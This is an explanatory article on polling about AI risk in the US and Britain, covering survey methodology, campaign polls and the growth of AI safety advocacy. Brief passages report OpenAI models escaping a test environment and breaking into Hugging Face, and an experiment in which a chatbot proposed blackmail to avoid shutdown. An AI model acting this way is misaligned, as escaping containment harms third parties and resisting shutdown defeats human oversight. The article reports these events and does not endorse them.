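# Public opinion on AI risk and the prospect of a broad coalition

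## What counts as AI risk, and how worry becomes a coalition

Public opinion on AI risk is what people believe about the dangers of artificial intelligence, how much those dangers matter to them, and what they want governments and companies to do. Researchers have polled people about AI for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of 189 opinion surveys from 2014 to 2023. The subject became political after ChatGPT gave the public access to a capable AI system in late 2022, especially in the United States, where Congress, the states, the White House and the AI companies now fight over regulation.

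Much of the argument concerns advanced AI risk, the danger that very capable AI causes catastrophe because humans lose control of it or deliberately misuse it. Some people who otherwise agree on little share this fear, so some campaigners hope for a broad coalition, in which organised groups from different parties, classes or faiths act together for a common demand. Others doubt that the concern is deep or uniform enough to hold such groups together. Some think a mass movement would do harm if it formed.

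### Three kinds of harm

The phrase "AI risk" covers everyday harms, deliberate misuse and loss of control, which have little in common except the technology. Everyday harms occur at work and at home, such as when an employer automates a job, a child confides in a chatbot, or a data centre pushes up the price of electricity. They can happen without anyone intending them, even when the AI works as its makers hoped. Deliberate misuse means using AI to hurt others, for example by cloning a voice to commit fraud or seeking help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The most extreme result would be human extinction, and the most commonly proposed cause is superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

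The evidence for these harms is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, found that AI-assisted scams and fraud were well documented. It found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations, such as writing. On biological weapons, the experts could report only that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because those developers could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons. The experts defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it.

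That judgement rested on evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and did not know of it for several days. The escape made the danger harder to treat as purely theoretical, though an escape that people discover within days is not yet loss of control in the experts' sense. The further claim that AI could cause human extinction is contested. A few months before the break-in, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

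Advanced AI risk includes loss of control and catastrophic misuse, such as an engineered pandemic. It does not include job loss or less severe misuse, such as phone scams that use cloned voices.

Pollsters often ask about all of this at once. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, reports that 64% of American adults hold this view. Those respondents may have been thinking of anything from their children's job prospects to human extinction. When the poll asked about separate goals for government, Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but differed on limiting environmental harm. A majority worried about AI may therefore consist of several smaller groups with different worries, only some of which would join a campaign about superintelligence.

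### How a survey reaches its figures

How pollsters recruit a sample matters more than its size. For a probability panel, they draw home addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population, then invite the people they reach to answer surveys regularly, mostly online. For an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up through advertisements, reward sites or a sign-up page. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each type, interviewed in the summer of 2021, with 28 benchmarks from government records and high-quality federal surveys. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

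Much of the error in opt-in samples seems to come from people who say yes to almost anything. In those samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least ten of sixteen yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 or 2% on the probability panels. On a question about an unusual or alarming belief, a few percentage points of careless yeses can look like a group of people who hold that belief. All three probability panels, however, overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points because they attract people who are interested in public affairs, so their members may seem readier to act on AI than the public as a whole is.

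No panel yields a sample that exactly matches the population, so pollsters weight the answers. The Argument's *How our surveys work* gives the example of a sample that is 59% women when the electorate is 54% women. The pollster multiplies each woman's answer by 54/59, or 0.92, and each man's by 46/41, or 1.12. Weighting makes estimates less precise because the quirks of people with larger weights count for more. Statisticians call the resulting growth in variance the design effect. For weighting alone, it is roughly the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. In this example it is 1.01, a 1% increase in variance, but correcting for age, race, education, region and past vote at the same time makes the weights vary much more. Many pollsters try to keep the design effect under 2. A 2016 tracking poll sometimes gave one participant 30 times the average weight,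 and badly overstated Donald Trump's support among Black voters as a result.

The margin of error puts a number on the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95% confidence level and for an answer near 50%, it is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in September 2026 and reported a margin of error of 2.9 points. The formula for a simple random sample of that size gives 2.1. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, and (2.9 / 2.12)² is about 1.9, so weighting and the design of the panel nearly doubled the variance. The survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people. A January 2026 project report from AmeriSpeak, the panel that AP-NORC uses, is consistent with this method. It lists 1,144 interviews, a design effect of 1.81 and a margin of 3.90 points, which matches the formula's result multiplied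 by the square root of 1.81.

A poll's margin of error is larger for subgroups, such as party supporters, than for the whole sample. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) for a July poll of 1,165 adults lists margins of 3.7 points overall, 5.4 for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans. The margin for the gap between the two parties is about 8 points (the square root of the sum of the squared party margins), so a five-point difference in a poll of that size could be noise. These margins also do not account for people who never answer. About a quarter of the households that NORC approached joined its panel, and 29.7% of the members it drew for the July poll completed it, a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. NORC weights by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 vote, but it cannot correct for traits on which it has no population figures, which might well include a general distrust of technology.

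The formula has no firm basis for opt-in samples, because the respondents weren't drawn at random. Langer (2026), who runs a polling firm, reminded colleagues in May that guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) calls a margin of sampling error for such samples "misleading". AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) allows pollsters to report a precision figure for them only with a detailed description of the model behind it. Some pollsters report a margin without that description. The Harvard Harris Poll (2025), an opt-in survey of 2,413 registered voters weighted on about ten characteristics, stated a margin of 1.99 points. That is the figure for a simple random sample of the same size, and it ignores the precision lost through weighting. Older research has the same problem. Dreksler and colleagues could classify 112 of the studies in their database,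 and only 18% of those used probability samples.

A newer suspicion is that chatbots fill in online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) described a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded the study and has not let outsiders test its detection tool.

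A report can be slanted even when the survey's sample is sound. In one British government survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 28% of adults saw more risk than benefit in AI and 14% saw more benefit than risk. A headline writer could say that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one and leave out the 43% who thought the risks and benefits were equal.

### From opinion to influence

Even if a good poll finds that a large majority fears advanced AI, whether that fear leads to action depends partly on salience, which is how much weight people give an issue compared with others. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible worries about AI.

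Campaigners try to change that ranking by framing, which means presenting an issue in terms of one aspect, such as jobs, children or extinction. The YouTuber Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it drew 10 million views.

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders to its supporters about which side of an issue to take. David Sacks, formerly the Trump White House's AI czar, gave Republican voters such a cue when he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex."

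A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that pushes an issue onto the public agenda, and the Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example so far. It set off inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general from both parties, but it did not settle what the issue was. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects that talk of "rogue" agents draws investigators away from the decisions of OpenAI's managers. The industry had acted much sooner. Perrigo reported that within about a week of the news, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance for open-source security tools, and many of them had signed a letter urging Washington not to ban AI models that anyone can download.

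Public opinion turns into influence in four steps: people share a view, give it enough priority to act on it, organise together, and win a common demand. Each step can fail even when the earlier ones have succeeded.

People may sincerely believe that AI could end in disaster and still vote based on food prices. They may also care a great deal and never organise. When an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, Instagram users cheered under their full names. Yet Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a march against the AI race in the same city a few weeks earlier drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Groups that do organise may win changes that don't reduce the danger. The commentator Anton Leicht expects a populist AI movement to take up data centres and child safety, because those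 issues attract supporters, and to drop existential risk.

Most of the evidence is only about shared views. Dreksler and colleagues used a database in which 88% of survey questions covered what people know or believe about AI and 7% covered behaviour. They warn that people's attitudes towards AI do not clearly predict their political behaviour.

The steps can happen out of order, since an organised group can raise the salience of its own cause. A small group with access to power can also try to bypass the public entirely. People in AI safety, the field that works to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, took this approach for about a decade.

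### The advocates' turn to the public

Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over that decade on grants and nonprofits that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The people they supported went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Advocates kept the public out of this effort because ordinary voters do not draft policy, and because publicity might start the race towards superintelligence that the field wanted to prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* was meant as a warning, but Transformer notes that it helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI.

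Two open letters in 2023 brought the argument about AI risk into the news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no particular policy, which made it easy to sign. More than 700 researchers and public figures signed it, according to *Do not accept*, a campaign site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both letters drew their influence from the standing of the people who signed, and they gave worried readers nothing to join.

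John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore, says he knew nothing about AI when he came across a 2023 TIME article by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, which predicted that a too-powerful AI would kill everyone on Earth. Sherman now runs a nonprofit that takes that warning to people outside the field. Within the field, doubts about the old strategy were growing. A survey in about 2024 asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, and their main complaints were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular.

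By 2025 money was moving towards mass media. The Future of Life Institute started a fund for digital creators and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit whose site *Superintelligent AI* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, paid established YouTubers to cover the subject. View counts reported by the Philadelphia Inquirer help explain why. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had together drawn just over 8,000 views, while one paid collaboration reached 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* reached 1.8 million. Watching a video does not necessarily persuade the viewer, and even Hank Green, the host who made the paid collaboration, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

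The effort widened in 2026. The Frame Fellowship trained about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output to deal with AI's effects on society. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, met Senator Bernie Sanders in February, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco march in March. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out the same month, with endorsements from unions, religious bodies and AI safety groups.

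Advocates disagree about whether this is progress. Leicht argues that the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could damage both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the constituencies that get involved will shape the result. Tone is also a concern. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he talked about burning down the labs. He said he regretted the remarks.

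Publicity also brought opposition. In September 2026, a wave of posts and articles accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) traced much of the promotion of these accusations to industry insiders and political groups, but acknowledged that the people warning about AI are numerous and well funded.

MIRI launched its *Do not accept* campaign in November, with a film for cinemas and plans for outdoor advertising in New York. On LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the campaign never defined superintelligence, so viewers might confuse the term with the Trump administration's name for AI, "Super Intelligence". rcc also complained that the film didn't explain why superintelligence would lead to extinction. Another reader thought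 the film was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

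## What polls find about fear of advanced AI

Most Americans tell pollsters they worry that AI could threaten human survival, and most want companies to develop it more slowly and under binding rules. These results depend heavily on the question. Polls about what sounds like the same danger have found anywhere from under 10% to 73% of people worried, and differences between the questions could explain that range without any of the polls being wrong.

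### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters ran surveys in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Quinnipiac University, which phones randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, got the highest figure. It asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all.

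Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. Respondents had to pick one, so more than a third of Americans may fear AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Both fears are about advanced AI, but they suggest different remedies. Someone who mainly fears terrorists might be content with tight limits on who can use a powerful model, but those limits would do little to reassure someone who fears the model itself.

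In Quinnipiac's polling, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, though agreeing with that doesn't imply support for any particular policy. When asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development, 86% still said yes and 9% were opposed. Quinnipiac then offered four courses that American AI companies might take. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety by 30%. Fewer than a quarter chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS also found that more people preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

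In AP-NORC's poll of 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 25% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. AP-NORC also found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one.

The firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, which the newspaper rounded up to "about two-thirds". The headline's majority includes the people who chose "moderate"; without them, the total is 37%. The poll's stated margin of error of 2.2 points does not account for weighting.

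Roser compared five other surveys, which measured the general mood about AI. All used probability samples, and all had more negative than positive answers. They include the Bentley University survey reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the survey in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the University of Pennsylvania survey in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

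| Survey | Interviews in 2026 | Question | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup | 3,270 adults, 4–11 May | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, 16 June–19 July | Will AI's impact on the US over ten years be negative or positive? | 39% | 35% | 18% |

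Whether a poll offers an "equal" answer matters a great deal. Quinnipiac's September question didn't, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 14 points above Gallup's figure. Some of that gap may exist because Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives and Gallup asked about society, but much of it probably comes from people who would have said "about equal" if they could.

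The hostility also varies by area. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, some in the spring and some in the summer. More people expected good than harm only in medical research, where the margin was 41 points. Privacy had the largest margin expecting harm, at 63 points, followed by children's safety online and jobs. In the summer wave, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

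### One fear, several questions

People can be concerned about something they think is very unlikely. A passenger told that their flight had a 1% chance of crashing would be very concerned, but would also agree that it would probably land. Many poll answers about AI may reflect this kind of concern. When Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked Americans to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%. Quinnipiac's wording sets an even lower bar, since a threat that "could potentially" arise need not be likely. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair as long as "a risk" can mean a small one.

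The one poll here that asked about both concern and likelihood for AI found little difference between them, although "likely" sounds like a stricter test than "concerned". In April 2023 YouGov, which polls through an opt-in panel, asked 1,000 American citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. It found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to end humanity. The gap could be much wider for other causes. An act of God worried 42%, but 62% thought it likely, presumably because some believers expect the end of the world without dreading it.

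The time frame may matter more. In the same poll, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% thought so for within a thousand years. When a question gives no time frame, respondents can each assume their own, so "likely" could mean within their children's lifetimes or within billions of years.

The choice of verb may matter as well. A Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025 found that 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity. In The Argument's June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), only 27% thought humanity likely to go extinct because of AI. "Destroy" could cover the ruin of civilisation, or a world in which people survive without any power, while extinction means that nobody survives. The polls also differed in pollster and date, so the 26-point gap can't all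 be attributed to the verb.

The figure falls much further when people are asked to choose among dangers. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). "Robots / artificial intelligence" got 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. The 16% would leave out a respondent who considered AI a serious danger but only the fourth most serious.

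Even fewer people name AI when they aren't given a list. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change. In a similar exercise in the United States by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, the figure for AI was about 7%. A list roughly doubles the British figure, and Rethink Priorities guesses that people may not think of AI unprompted but find the idea plausible once someone raises it, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly. These figures are old, and the unprompted share could well be higher after a summer of news about escaped AI agents.

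| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| There was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 63% |
| AI was likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| They were concerned that AI would end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
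| Humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, reported by Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI was among the likeliest causes of extinction on a list | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| AI was among three causes of extinction they thought of themselves | Rethink Priorities, Britain, summer 2024 | 9% |

Stringing such figures together can produce any trend, including ones that, as far as anyone can tell from these polls, did not happen. Fear of AI appears to have more than quadrupled in a year if the series runs from 16% in August 2025 to 73% in September 2026, and to have halved in eight months if it runs from Yahoo/YouGov's 53% to The Argument's 27%.

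### What has changed since 2021

Pollsters can measure a trend only by repeating a question in the same words, and few questions about AI have been repeated this way. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI cover a single point in time.

Pew has one of the longest series of polls on AI. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023. It has barely moved since, at 51%, 50% and 52% in the following three years. Most of the change came in the months after ChatGPT's release, before the incidents and warnings of 2026. Roser points out that the 2021 question included a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The later waves used the newer wording, so the change in wording doesn't explain the jump between 2022 and 2023.

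In Bentley-Gallup's series, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's figures for the same years show no such dip. Perhaps people grew more comfortable with what AI was doing at the time but stayed uneasy about its future. Quinnipiac found that opinion worsened similarly over the past year. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025. September's 53% is within the noise of that figure, so the summer's events did not visibly worsen people's expectations for their own lives.

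None of those questions is about extinction, but YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) put the share at 43% that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives 36% for the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Fear of extinction therefore fell after the alarm of spring 2023 and had returned to roughly its earlier level two years later, while AI became far more capable. The later samples have about 1,100 people each and margins of around 4 points, so the overall dip is fairly secure but the size of each change is uncertain.

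According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives did not change. Unless moderates became much less worried, the public as a whole is more worried about extinction than it was in 2023.

### Polls that campaigners pay for

Groups that want tighter control of AI publish many polls on it, and they have an obvious interest in the result. The AI Policy Institute, which favours binding rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10–11 June 2026. The most striking figures in its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), come from three agree-or-disagree statements. Of those surveyed, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that the risk of losing control is serious and Congress should ensure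 it is addressed, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it.

This format inflates agreement. Some members of opt-in panels agree with almost anything, and respondents here heard no opposing argument. The statement about Congress also contains two claims, so a voter who wanted Congress to look into the matter but doubted that the risk was serious had no accurate answer to give. The off-switch question included no downside or mechanism, so respondents had little reason to disagree, and only 6% did.

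The institute also posed forced choices between two policies, and says that most of its policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. That description seems generous for the choice with the widest margin, in which 78% favored mandatory standards and 8% favored no regulation. The option for standards mentioned preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. Under the option against regulation, users would be responsible for anything illegal they did. An opponent of regulation would more likely have mentioned medical progress or competition with China.

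Polls by organisations with no stake in the matter show that the support for standards is real, even if the institute's measurement of it was biased. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent standards, compared with the institute's 78%, and its question, unlike the institute's, mentioned a drawback. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. There is some reason to be wary of the institute's sample, however, because concern in it rises steeply with age, whereas in Annenberg's and Gallup's probability samples young adults are more negative about AI than older adults.

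Support for a halt is much more fragile. The institute asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute sensibly interprets the 63% as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a vote for prohibition.

Other polls fit this pattern. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted development paused because AI is already "good enough", and 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, only 30% chose to stop. A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause since its open letter of 2023, found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many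 people must have backed both. A campaigner could cite these polls to claim that two-thirds of Americans want to stop advanced AI, and an industry lobbyist could use them to claim that four-fifths don't.

Some poll questions strongly encourage a particular answer. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave developing biological or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users as examples. Almost any technology could be used dangerously, and the examples gave respondents a reason to say yes. Surprisingly, only 63% said yes, while 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

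Campaigners can also overstate what a sound poll found. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote in an April memo that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Its evidence includes the finding that 97% of Americans want AI safety to be subject to rules, which is also Gallup's figure. But people can want rules for AI without opposing its development. In the AI Policy Institute's own poll, two in three voters preferred regulated progress to a ban. Gallup's respondents also disagreed about who should write the rules. 54% wanted the government to do it and 53% wanted companies to draw up a shared set, and people could choose both.

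### Britain and the Netherlands

People in other Western countries seem to think about extinction much as Americans do. In the open-ended surveys, 9% of Britons and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, compared with about 7% of Americans. When given a list of causes, 17% of Britons picked AI in 2023, almost the same as the American figure in 2025. Nuclear war and climate change came well ahead of AI in both countries.

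YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18% of Britons associated AI first with the risk to humanity's survival, while half associated it first with everyday life, such as jobs and society. It came out in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when newspapers were full of warnings about the end of humanity.

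The British want regulation at least as much as Americans do. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* (2026) found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. It also made people choose between safety and economic opportunity on six policies. They favoured regulation by between three and seven to one on four policies, including independent oversight and child safety, but split almost evenly on digital identity and access to health service data. Diffusion nevertheless concludes that people "pick safety every time" and calls the result a settled consensus, which is too strong when two of the six choices were nearly tied. Britons seem willing to accept some risk where they can see what they would get in return.

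All of this evidence comes from rich Western democracies. It doesn't show what people think in China or India, where hopes for the technology may be quite different.

### Do people invent their answers?

Many respondents may have had no opinion about AI and human survival until a pollster phoned to ask. In March 2026, 53% of adults said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, according to trend figures from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Yet when Quinnipiac asked about human survival in September, only about 2% gave no answer.

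YouGov's poll of April 2023 gives this suspicion some support. Before the pollster had named any cause, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. When later asked about nuclear weapons causing it, 66% were concerned. That is odd, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons ought to fear extinction. YouGov suggests that merely mentioning a cause makes people more likely to express concern. According to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of respondents in March 2026 were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, close to the 43% who had said so of AI in June 2025. Some of the fear in these polls may be a general unease that people attach to whatever the pollster mentions, though people asked about a dangerous technology in 2026 may well have been thinking of AI.

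Other evidence suggests that people do not make up their answers on the spot. If they did, changing the earlier questions should change the answers, and YouGov's April 2023 poll was partly a test of this. A previous poll had asked about a pause in AI development, quoting a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", before it asked about extinction. Critics thought this had frightened people into saying they were concerned. YouGov therefore moved the pause question to the end, listed AI with eight other dangers and let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% said they were concerned.

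YouGov also randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the pause question. Support was 57% for a bare version, 61% for one that quoted the warning, and 60% for one that added the critics' reply. With about 330 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. A few days earlier, the version with the warning had received 69% support in the larger poll. The wording was the same, so the 8-point drop suggests that the surrounding questions or the week's news can affect support more than the arguments in the question do.

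The most direct test is to ask the same people twice. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July, and correlated each person's two answers. On AI's expected impact on the country the correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 would mean that the earlier answer gave no clue to the later one. Suppose each answer combines a lasting opinion with a random error, and the errors are about as large in both waves. Then

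correlation = variance of lasting opinions / (variance of lasting opinions + variance of errors),

and 0.64 means that lasting opinions account for about 64% of the differences between people. The remaining 36% is carelessness, guesswork or a genuine change of mind. For comparison, the correlation for how often people used AI was 0.66, and nobody needs to invent an opinion to answer that. People's expectations of AI were about as consistent as their reports of their own habits.

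The figure over-represents people with opinions. It covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 respondents, probably because Annenberg left out those who were unsure in either wave.

Not every pollster has found such steady opinion. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. "Good" led by 20 points in July 2025 but by only 1 point in December. Sampling error alone could hardly explain that drop, and Gallup and Quinnipiac also found opinion of AI worsening between 2025 and 2026, so much of the shift may be real. But a public whose opinion changes that much in five months has not made up its mind about AI. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and people probably hold their views on something so remote less firmly than their views on whether AI will be good for the country.

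## How high AI ranks among voters' concerns, and which warnings move people to act

Few of the Americans who expect AI to wipe out humanity treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. That is about 93% of those who expected extinction, or between 89% and 96% allowing for rounding.

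About 27% of voters foresee extinction from AI, and 25% foresee it without ranking AI highly, so only about 2%, some 60 people in the sample, both foresee extinction and put AI in their top two issues. Another 4% put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely. AI is therefore a top issue for about 7% of those who expect extinction (2 out of 27) and about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). These numbers are so small and rounded that the two shares could easily be equal. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have almost no bearing on whether a voter treats AI as an important issue, and most of those who do treat it as one probably have other harms in mind.

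### Why the fear ranks so low

The simplest explanation is that voters had more pressing worries. Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, Gallup reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Pew also found the economy on top, and clear majorities in both parties called the future of democracy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Supporters of both parties wanted the next Congress to concentrate on costs and Iran (Associated Press, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

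A question that allows only two answers leaves out most of people's concerns, but AI does not seem to rank just below the top two. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents considered AI a lesser problem than war, unemployment, mental health or climate change.

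Distance in time probably matters too. When Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Voters who think the danger is decades away can reasonably put immediate concerns such as rent first. But much of the damage from climate change is also decades away, and Seismic's respondents still ranked it above AI. The difference may be that people can already see some of the damage from climate change. Jain argues that the danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until they notice effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected a right to abortion. Polls showed that overturning it was unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022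 until the Supreme Court overturned it.

People may also feel there is nothing they can do. In Rethink Priorities' poll, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly linked to daily worry about AI than expecting extinction was. One reason Rethink Priorities suggested is that people feel more able to do something about problems such as job loss, so they think about them more. People who fear extinction can't prepare for it the way workers can retrain, and those who are also among the 39% of adults who trust neither party on AI have no obvious way to vote on the issue either.

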